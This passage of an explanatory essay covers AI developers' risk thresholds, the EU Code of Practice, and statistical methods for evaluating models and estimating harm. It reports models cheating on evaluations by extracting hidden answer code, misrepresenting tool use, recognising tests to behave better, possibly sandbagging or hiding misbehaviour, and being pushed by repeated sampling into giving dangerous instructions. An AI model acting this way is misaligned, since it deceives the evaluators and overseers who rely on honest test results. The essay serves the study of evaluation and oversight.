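The companies differ in how firmly they commit themselves, which the table does not show. Anthropic gives two responses for each threshold, one that it plans to carry out whatever its competitors do and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry. For models that could help to create novel biological weapons, it plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

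At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, but management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A critical post from 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the document commits the company to little because it doesn't state a level of assurance. This is a serious gap. The city's upper threshold would mean just as little if it didn't specify whether reviewers must catch 50% of errors or 95%.

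Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework, as its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard such a definition is to write. A model can meet it by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Alternatively, the company can observe or expect a doubling in the rate of AI progress, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling here means as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled rate would give

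$$9^2 = 81$$

times in one year. Twice as many researchers, or researchers who are each twice as productive, need not produce anything like this.

Anthropic revised this definition twice in the first five months after it took effect in February 2026. In April, it clarified that the definition refers to progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded a case that readers had raised, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but overall progress stays constant or slows because of other obstacles.

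### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, calls for more structure than the company frameworks offer. Signing is voluntary, but the Code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

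For each such risk, signatories define tiers based on what a model can do, and may also include its propensities or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above anything the model has reached. Signatories may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that the Code singles out: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

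A tier doesn't settle by itself whether a risk is acceptable. Signatories have to explain how they will use the tiers to decide this, and justify why that use keeps each risk, and all of them together, acceptable. They must also apply a safety margin that allows for

- changes in the source of the risk, such as a model that gains abilities after its assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as tests that failed to bring out the model's best performance, or a poor record of similar assessments; and
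- safeguards that fail, for example because users find a way around them.

The Code doesn't set the size of this margin. If the risk is unacceptable, or can be expected to become unacceptable soon, the developer must restrict or withdraw the model or strengthen its safeguards before continuing.

Signatories estimate both the probability and the severity of harm, but the estimates need not be numerical. They may give a verbal score such as "moderate", a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact", or a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros. This flexibility is sensible where data are scarce, but it makes estimates from different developers hard to compare, since one company may rate a risk "moderate" that another would rate "high".

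The Code requires signatories to estimate in their frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on surveys and on forecasts made jointly with other companies, but they must state their assumptions. If a developer expects to reach the next tier in eight months but needs a year to build the safeguards, it then learns of the problem while it still has time to act.

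### The zone of ambiguity

In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it struggled to apply measurable tiers because its preset capability levels were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models had clearly approached some thresholds, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed them.

Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models pass most of its quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It can't argue strongly that the risk is high either, because passing a quick test of knowledge doesn't show that a model would help someone make a weapon. Anthropic supported a trial of people doing real laboratory work, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the results arrive.

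Anthropic had already run into a similar problem with its numerical safety margin. Its first policy called for a buffer between the current model and the threshold, equal to scaling up the model sixfold. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this buffer and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed number with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would change the results.

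Automated research may be the closest call so far. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration below its threshold of a factor of two. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The measure is too uncertain to meaningfully distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned against that view.

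Zinner reports that Anthropic then told investors, in a filing of 10 November, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and from its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The policy allows this because it counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Counting expected doublings gains time, because benchmark results show faster research only after that research has happened. But outsiders can't check the determination without the forecasts behind it, and Zinner notes that Anthropic has kept some of them confidential.

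A developer can decide before testing what it will do if the results are unclear. It might add safeguards only when tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, or whenever it cannot show that the model hasn't. In biology, Anthropic applied safeguards as a precaution while it was still uncertain. OpenAI did something similar with its model Astra. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) states that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. About three weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. For severe harms, the cautious rule seems clearly better, provided the developer accepts that it will sometimes restrict a harmless model.

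More broadly, Anthropic responded by moving from preset levels to argued cases. Its earlier policies tied capability levels to AI Safety Levels, which were lists of specific controls. For future models, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue, such as that small groups won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the model or stealing its weights. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, moves in the same direction. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier training run of a certain type continues, though it treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

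Argued cases can include evidence that no one foresaw when they wrote the rules, but somebody has to judge whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic concedes that parties may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. A company that writes and accepts its own argument has much the same freedom as the product owner who lowered the cost of a wrong letter.

### Have the commitments become looser?

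Critics say that Anthropic's new policy binds the company less. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, that version 3 of the policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk.

The texts support his claim. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep risks "below acceptable levels". In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its closest competitors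 can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their safeguards. Neither promise applies if several companies are closely matched and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic evidently considers that situation likely, since the company uses it to explain the change.

The company says this is because risk depends on the whole industry. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it argues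 that this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

Anthropic still sometimes delays when the policy doesn't require it to, a freedom that version 3.1 made explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in November 2026 the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. This supports the claim that Anthropic takes safety seriously, but outsiders can't tell from a voluntary delay what the company will do when delaying would hurt it more.

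The zone of ambiguity is a good reason to replace fixed tests with arguments, but not to make a pause depend on competitors, because a developer can promise to pause whenever it lacks a convincing argument. Anthropic did nearly this in October 2024, when it stopped relying on prespecified tests, asked for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from the thresholds, and kept its commitment not to deploy without adequate safeguards. The weaker promise of 2026 therefore has to rest on the argument about competition. The strength of that argument depends on whether having one careful company at the frontier reduces overall risk by more than the company adds by speeding up the race, and critics such as thezvi doubt that it does.

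### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

Competition is also one of the best reasons to let regulators set the limits. If a company that keeps to a strict limit would fall behind rivals that ignore it, a rule that binds all of them removes the problem. Anthropic accepts this in its policy, which says that the recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers must make a case for safety and which cases are adequate. The experts and frameworks described earlier also favoured a public role in setting acceptable risk.

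In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for legislation with five elements, including compulsory risk assessments and independent tests. Under his proposal, as summarised in La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, regulators could block models that pose an unacceptable risk, and could stop training or deployment if a model passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Federal law would set a minimum, and states could adopt stricter rules in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

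A limit for all developers can differ from one that a company sets for itself. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day wait.

Companies can reasonably argue for keeping some of the work of setting thresholds, because they know their models best and definitions can become outdated faster than a legislature can amend them. Anthropic's threshold for automated research became outdated within months. But this argument applies to measuring a capability, not to deciding how many deaths or how large a chance of catastrophe society should accept. A regulator could set the acceptable risk and the standard of evidence, and let developers propose tests and update them as the models change.

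The EU Code does not go this far. It requires signatories to set and justify criteria, but the companies choose the level of risk, and the Commission's AI Office can only challenge their choice. Legislation can also be too weak to help. Calvin criticised a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his view, set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. The most important thresholds in such a law may be those that set how much evidence a regulator needs before it can act.

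## What a test score says about the deployed system

Suppose the city now runs its test. It draws 400 letters at random from last year's post, has the complete system draft a reply to each, and asks experienced civil servants to check the drafts for errors. Six contain an error, a rate of 1.5%. Review is worth its cost above the break-even rate of 0.94%, and the city shouldn't use the model above 6.25%, so a rate of 1.5% supports using the model and keeping the review. However, a different 400 letters would probably have given a different rate.

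### What 400 letters can settle

A 95% confidence interval is a range of error rates that fit the sample reasonably well. The method behind it should produce a range containing the true rate in about 95% of samples. For pass/fail results, testers can use the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured rate, *n* is the number of cases and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Six errors in 400 cases give an interval of about 0.7% to 3.2%.

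The simpler textbook formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), gives 0.3% to 2.7%. If none of the 400 letters had errors, it would give 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the model never makes a mistake. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases and recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also chooses Wilson intervals for pass/fail data, after comparing methods on synthetic and real test results.

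If reviewers catch 80% of errors, the city can rule out that the model is too poor to use, because the whole interval lies below the upper threshold of 6.25%. If they catch only 60%, that threshold drops to about 3.1%, which is just inside the interval, so the city can no longer rule this out. The sample contains only six errors, too few to show how good the reviewers are. If they caught five, the interval for their catch rate would run from 44% to 97%. The city would learn more by planting a hundred known errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

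The break-even rate of 0.94% lies inside the interval, so the test doesn't settle whether the city can drop review. If the measured rate stayed at 1.5%, the city would need about 1,130 letters before the whole interval lay above 0.94%. Unnecessary review costs 38 cents a letter if the true rate is 0.7%, while dropping review costs 3.62 euros a letter if the true rate is 3.2%. The city should therefore keep the review for now, and the reviewed letters will add to the evidence.

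Now suppose the supplier offers an improved version, and the city wants to show that its error rate is below 0.94%. If the rate were exactly 0.94%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random letters would be

$$(1 - 0.0094)^n.$$

This falls below 5% at about 320 letters. Dividing 3 by the rate in question gives approximately the same number. The two-sided Wilson interval is stricter and would require slightly more than 400.

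| Rate to rule out | Decision it bears on | Cases needed, all without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% of drafts with an error | Whether to use the model at all | About 50 |
| 0.94% of drafts with an error | Whether to drop review | About 320 |
| 0.2% of posted replies with a wrong deadline | Whether the system keeps to the city's limit | About 1,500 |
| One severe failure in 100,000 requests | Whether a developer can release widely | About 300,000 |

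If the model makes one error, the required sample rises from 320 letters to about 505. A good model can also fail such a test by bad luck. With a true error rate of 0.5%, it has only a 20% chance of getting through 320 letters without an error, so the city should plan for a larger sample that allows a few errors. The safety margin of requiring a tested error rate of 0.5% is not enough on its own, because two errors in 400 letters would meet that requirement but the interval would still reach 1.8%.

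### Repeated tests and missing letters

The figure of 320 assumes one test on fresh letters. Suppose the supplier rewrites the model's instructions ten times without improving it, and the true error rate stays at 0.94%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing a fresh test of 320 letters, so the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If the supplier tests several versions and shows the city only the best result, the claimed 95% confidence no longer holds. The city should ask how many versions the supplier tried, then test the chosen one on letters nobody used in choosing it. For the same reason, correcting the instructions until the six errors in the original 400 letters disappear shows only that the system now handles those letters.

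Running 32 letters ten times each is useful for showing how much the replies vary, but the 320 replies aren't independent cases because they cover only 32 residents' problems.

Unrepresentative letters can do more damage than a small sample. Suppose objections to fines make up 10% of the post, but the sample contains none because staff keep them in another filing system. If the model makes errors in 0.2% of ordinary replies and 10% of replies to objections, the overall rate is

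$$0.9 \times 0.2\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 1.18\%,$$

which is above the break-even rate. A larger sample from the same files would not reveal this. The city could instead sample each type of letter separately and weight the results by its share of the post.

Marking errors can also distort the rate. If the city used another AI model to mark the drafts and that model wrongly flagged 1% of correct ones, the city would count about four errors in 400 drafts even if there were none. People should check a sample of the model's judgements, including drafts it passed.

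### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 requests. The chance that it never appears in 10,000 independent tests is

$$(1 - 0.00001)^{10{,}000} \approx 90\%.$$

But a developer should expect it about 100 times in 10 million requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that events nobody observed during development can become prominent in use.

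*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of requests, and notes that the result depends on what counts as a failure. It compares a strict definition, which counts only harmful outputs, with broader ones that also count failures to refuse, and then gibberish as well.

A city that sends 50,000 letters a year would expect a one-in-100,000 failure about once every two years. The everyday error rate probably matters more to its decision than this rare failure. A developer serving millions of people has to care about the rare failure if it could cause serious harm.

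*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from much smaller tests. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may still answer it on one try in a thousand. The paper calls this chance the request's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by repeating the request many times. For one specific answer, they can instead calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

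The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each request in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Take the ten highest and convert each to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$.
3. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest probability in a larger set, such as 100,000 requests.

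If one request in *n* scores at least $\psi_n$, the line is

$$-\log n = a\psi_n + b,$$

where *a* is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reasons to expect a straight line at the top of many distributions.

In an invented example, one test request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The size of the exponent falls from 4 to 3, so it is multiplied by 0.75. The method assumes that the same happens with each further tenfold increase in requests, which gives 2.25 for one request in 10,000 and about 1.69 for one in 100,000. The worst request in 100,000 would therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, even if none of the 1,000 test requests produced it when each was tried once.

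The same forecasts give the chance of at least one failure when each of *n* requests gets one answer:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

This can be high even when every individual probability is low.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using four of Anthropic's Claude models. From sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

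The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were much closer than that, so some must have been very far off. A developer can use such a forecast as a warning that testing has missed something, but it hardly proves that a risk is just below a limit.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed answer or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability that it would produce any useful instructions. The method also assumes that test requests resemble later ones, but attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for sets of requests at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, so the method's accuracy for billions of requests remains unproven.

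### Later methods for rare failures

Several later methods measure rare failures with less computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single try can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. When the model gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

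Angell and colleagues reduced the number of tries needed by altering the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, then correcting for the change. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as one hundredth of a failure. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's internals, which a city using a hosted service doesn't have. The researchers also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one request is of little use for predicting similar ones.

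Another approach breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If one request in ten reaches the first level of severity, and a tenth of the requests at each level reach the next, one request in 100,000 reaches the fifth. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) multiplies probabilities in this way and targets events as rare as one in a billion.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, do the same without access to a model's internals. They estimate the probability of excessively long outputs from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they caution that the results are reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use. A buyer could use the results to compare two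 models, but not to predict failures over the next year.

The newest of these methods, from *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), devotes more samples to half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains the model so that forecasts of its rare failures become more accurate.

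A developer can test for less rare failures by replaying real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the new model write another. Graders then count the undesired answers. The city's test on past letters is a small version of this method.

OpenAI's estimates of how often behaviours would occur in its GPT-5 series typically differed by a factor of 1.5 from the rates it later measured in use. OpenAI doesn't expect its estimation method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

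*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for prohibited content whose frequency changed substantially between models, the simulation predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, was right 54% of the time. But across all 20 behaviours in the GPT-5.4 study, the simulation was not reliably better than assuming that nothing would change.

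One of the study's predictions was far too low. The simulation predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 messages, GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The city could make a similar mistake by replaying letters with today's database of rules instead of the one staff had when the letters arrived.

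### How the set-up changes the number

The tools a tester gives a model can change what the test measures. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of finding a security flaw in software. The model may remember the flaw if it appeared in the training data, or may look up a published description if it can search the internet. Switching the internet off prevents the lookup but makes the test unrealistic, because real attackers have internet access.

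The harness, the software that connects a model to its task, can greatly affect a test score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on a test in which a model must work out unfamiliar games without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets the model keep only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

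These are the best results from each harness, at different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting in both, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%. Astra reached 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning set to "none", so the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness, which Sol used, Astra scored 62.7%, still a very large improvement.

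Scoring rules can change a result substantially. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding those attempts gave 71 hours.

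| Result | What the testers did | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Sol, 11.3 hours | Counted cheating as failure | How much work a deployer can expect within the rules |
| Sol, 71 hours | Discarded attempts with cheating | Hardly any, because the interval runs from 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Sol, over 270 hours | Counted cheating as success | Whether a developer can use these tasks to rule out a dangerous ability (it can't) |
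| Astra, 62.7% | Used the same simple harness for every provider | Which provider's model does better under equal conditions |
| Astra, 99.9% | Used OpenAI's own memory features | What a buyer using those features could get, and how much ability safeguards must allow for |

METR considers none of the three time horizons robust. It still concluded that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but it gets little of its support from the time horizons. A company choosing a coding assistant should also consider the cheating, because a model that cheats on tests may need closer supervision than its time horizon suggests.

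The safeguards in place during a test also have to match the decision. A deployer should test with the filters and instructions it will use. A developer that wants to know what an attacker could achieve should test with safeguards off as well. For example, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and what METR calls a "railfree" version.

### What a failed test shows

A model that completes a task can evidently do it under those conditions, but a failure may only mean that the testers chose poor instructions or the wrong tools. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a certain type of software flaw. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

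How much a failed test should reassure a developer depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability. Suppose an assessor starts with even odds that the model has it, and the test would reveal it 60% of the time. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%.$$

If the test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the figure falls to about 5%. In practice nobody knows this detection rate. Barnett and Thiergart argue that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's best performance, and they conclude that tests can't set an upper bound on what a model can do.

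For misuse, testers don't need such a bound. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that getting more out of the model than any attacker could would be enough, though they consider current tests far from meeting this standard. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers try to match the effort and techniques that relevant attackers would use. Some maintain versions trained to refuse less, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for inability. A failure under these conditions is much better evidence than a failure on an ordinary benchmark that attackers, or at least amateurs, couldn't get the model to succeed either.

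This evidence also goes out of date, because techniques often improve quickly after a model's release. The Forum suggests treating results as valid for a limited time and notes that attackers may combine several models with complementary strengths. A developer that releases the weights can't act on a later retest, so it should require stronger evidence before concluding that an ability is absent.

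The city only needs to know how the model performs with the city's instructions and database, not what a specialist could achieve with it. If the model fails the test, better instructions might help, but the city should then test the changed system on new letters.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or tests. It labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones, and almost 100% of those from traditional tests, which were made up mostly of artificial examples.

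A model's ability to tell tests from real use matters most for propensity tests. In a hypothetical example, a model misbehaves in 2% of the cases it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognises 95% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1%. In real use, where it mistakes only 5% of requests for tests, the rate is 1.9%, or 19 times as high. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 0.1% more precisely.

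OpenAI's labels measure only whether a model recognises a test, not whether it behaves differently as a result. Still, a clean result on a test the model can recognise is weak evidence of good behaviour. A bad result remains informative, because the model misbehaved even though it could recognise the test. Barnett and Thiergart similarly argue that traps that give a model a chance to do harm apparently unobserved can reveal bad intentions but can't show that it has none.

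A model that recognizes it is being tested can also distort ability tests by deliberately performing badly to hide what it can do. Some researchers propose extra training to bring out the hidden ability. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this might work where people can supply examples of good performance, but not where the ability exceeds that of humans.

Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues, but replaying is harder for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, because a simulated agent can't safely send real emails or change live files. OpenAI used another model to imitate the tools' responses and gave it the original files and records of earlier tool use. A checker tried to tell simulated runs from real ones. With these additions, the simulated runs passed as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% and close to the 50% expected if the checker were guessing.

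METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment and cheating openly. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the open misbehaviour, because OpenAI might then catch worse misbehaviour too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that determining whether a model had improved or was just hiding its misbehaviour better would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which outside testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

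## From test results to scenarios and estimates of harm

The city can count errors in its own letters, so its test comes close to measuring the harm itself. A developer worried about fraud can test whether its model writes a convincing email to an accounts department, but whether anyone loses money also depends on how many criminals use the model, what else they need, and how companies and banks respond. To get from the test result to a loss in euros, the developer has to write out a scenario and estimate each part of it.

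*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an actor's resources to a ladder for reaching it. The rungs are money, skills, materials and access, and a model can add some of the missing ones. The same model may enable a well-equipped group to cause the harm but leave a beginner far from able to, so a test result means little until the developer has decided which actor it is considering.

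### A fraud scenario, step by step

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that writes fluent business correspondence in many languages. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The developer first names an actor, an aim and a bottleneck. The actors are organised groups that already know how to move stolen money, and their aim is to persuade companies to pay false invoices. Their bottleneck is language, because few members can correspond convincingly with an accounts department abroad. If the groups were short of bank accounts instead of writers, the model would hardly help them.

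Next, the developer needs a baseline, the loss without the model. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim 500,000 euros, the yearly loss is

$$100 \times 10 \times 0.02 \times 500{,}000 = 10 \text{ million euros}.$$

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) criticise developers who compare a new model only with earlier AI models, because each release can then look harmless. If each of five releases raises losses by 10% over the previous one, losses rise by 61% in total. Developers can avoid this problem by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline from before criminals used AI.

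It then looks for evidence on each part of the calculation.

| Estimate | Evidence for the baseline | Evidence on the model's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Police and bank records | Interviews with investigators, since no test of the model shows who will take up fraud |
| Attempts per group | Reported attempts | Time the model saves on each exchange |
| Success per attempt | Share of reported attempts that ended in a payment | A trial in which consenting staff receive messages written with and without the model |
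| Loss per success | Insurance claims | Little reason to expect a change |

Suppose that staff in the trial act on 6% of the messages written without the model and on 9% of those written with it. The model has made messages 1.5 times as effective, so the developer raises the success rate from 2% to 3%. It also judges that faster writing will let each group make 15 attempts a year instead of 10. The yearly loss becomes

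$$100 \times 15 \times 0.03 \times 500{,}000 = 22.5 \text{ million euros},$$

of which the model adds 12.5 million. Neither increase is larger than 50%, but together they more than double the loss.

The step from 9% of messages to 3% of attempts is the weak point, because it assumes that the checks a company makes before paying will stop the same share of frauds as before. If those checks catch all the extra frauds, the success rate stays at 2% and the loss is 15 million. If the model also helps with the forged documents and follow-up questions that come later, the rate might reach 6% and the loss 45 million. A larger trial of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but not this uncertainty, because the trial stops before anyone pays.

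### Finding the estimate worth testing

To see which estimate drives the answer, the developer can vary them one at a time and hold the others at their central values.

| Estimate | Plausible range | Loss with the model (million euros) | Added by the model (million euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt with the model | 2% to 6% | 15 to 45 | 5 to 35 |
| Attempts per group with the model | 12 to 18 | 18 to 27 | 8 to 17 |
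| Loss per success, with or without the model | 400,000 to 600,000 euros | 18 to 27 | 10 to 15 |
| Number of groups, with or without the model | 80 to 120 | 18 to 27 | 10 to 15 |

The last three rows have the same effect on the total loss, but uncertainty about attempts has more effect on the amount the model adds. An error in the loss per success or the number of groups also changes the baseline, so part of the error cancels out.

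Suppose the developer sets a risk threshold of 20 million euros in added expected fraud a year. Only the success rate could push the estimate over this limit by itself, which would happen above 4%. The developer should therefore spend its testing budget on a trial that continues to the payment decision, since better insurance data would be unlikely to change the deployment decision.

Suppose safeguards (account checks and filters) deny useful help to 60 of the 100 groups. Those 60 carry on as before and cause losses of 6 million euros, while the other 40 cause 9 million. The total is 15 million, 5 million above the baseline. Even with a 6% success rate, the model would add 14 million, which is within the limit. To stay within the limit at that rate, the safeguards must deny useful help to at least 43 groups, which gives the testers a concrete target. That target is probably too low, though,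 because the groups that get past the safeguards are likely to be more skilled than average.

### Methods in use

Some evaluators report a capability level without going on to estimate harm. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* (2025), by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes one way to do this. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a cut-off chosen in advance, such as 10%.

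| Difficulty | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 95% | 80% | 12% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 45% | 15% | 12% | 0% |

Both models count as level 4 with a cut-off of 10%, but with a cut-off of 50%, A is at level 3 and B at level 1. The right cut-off depends on how often an attacker can try. Ten independent attempts at a 12% chance give a 72% chance of at least one success, but a single failure may alert the victim. Irregular accepts that a single number loses detail but defends using one because decision-makers often need it. It also points out that the level doesn't indicate risk until somebody has worked out which combinations of abilities a particular attack requires.

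Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate harm as yearly losses in dollars in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Their project, led by the organisation SaferAI, covers nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each scenario uses the same four factors as the fraud example: actors, attempts, success and damage. They split success into steps from a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics and multiply the steps' probabilities, each conditional on the step before. Errors in these probabilities compound quickly. An attack with five steps succeeds 33% of the time if each step has an 80% chance of success, and 59% of the time if each has a 90% chance.

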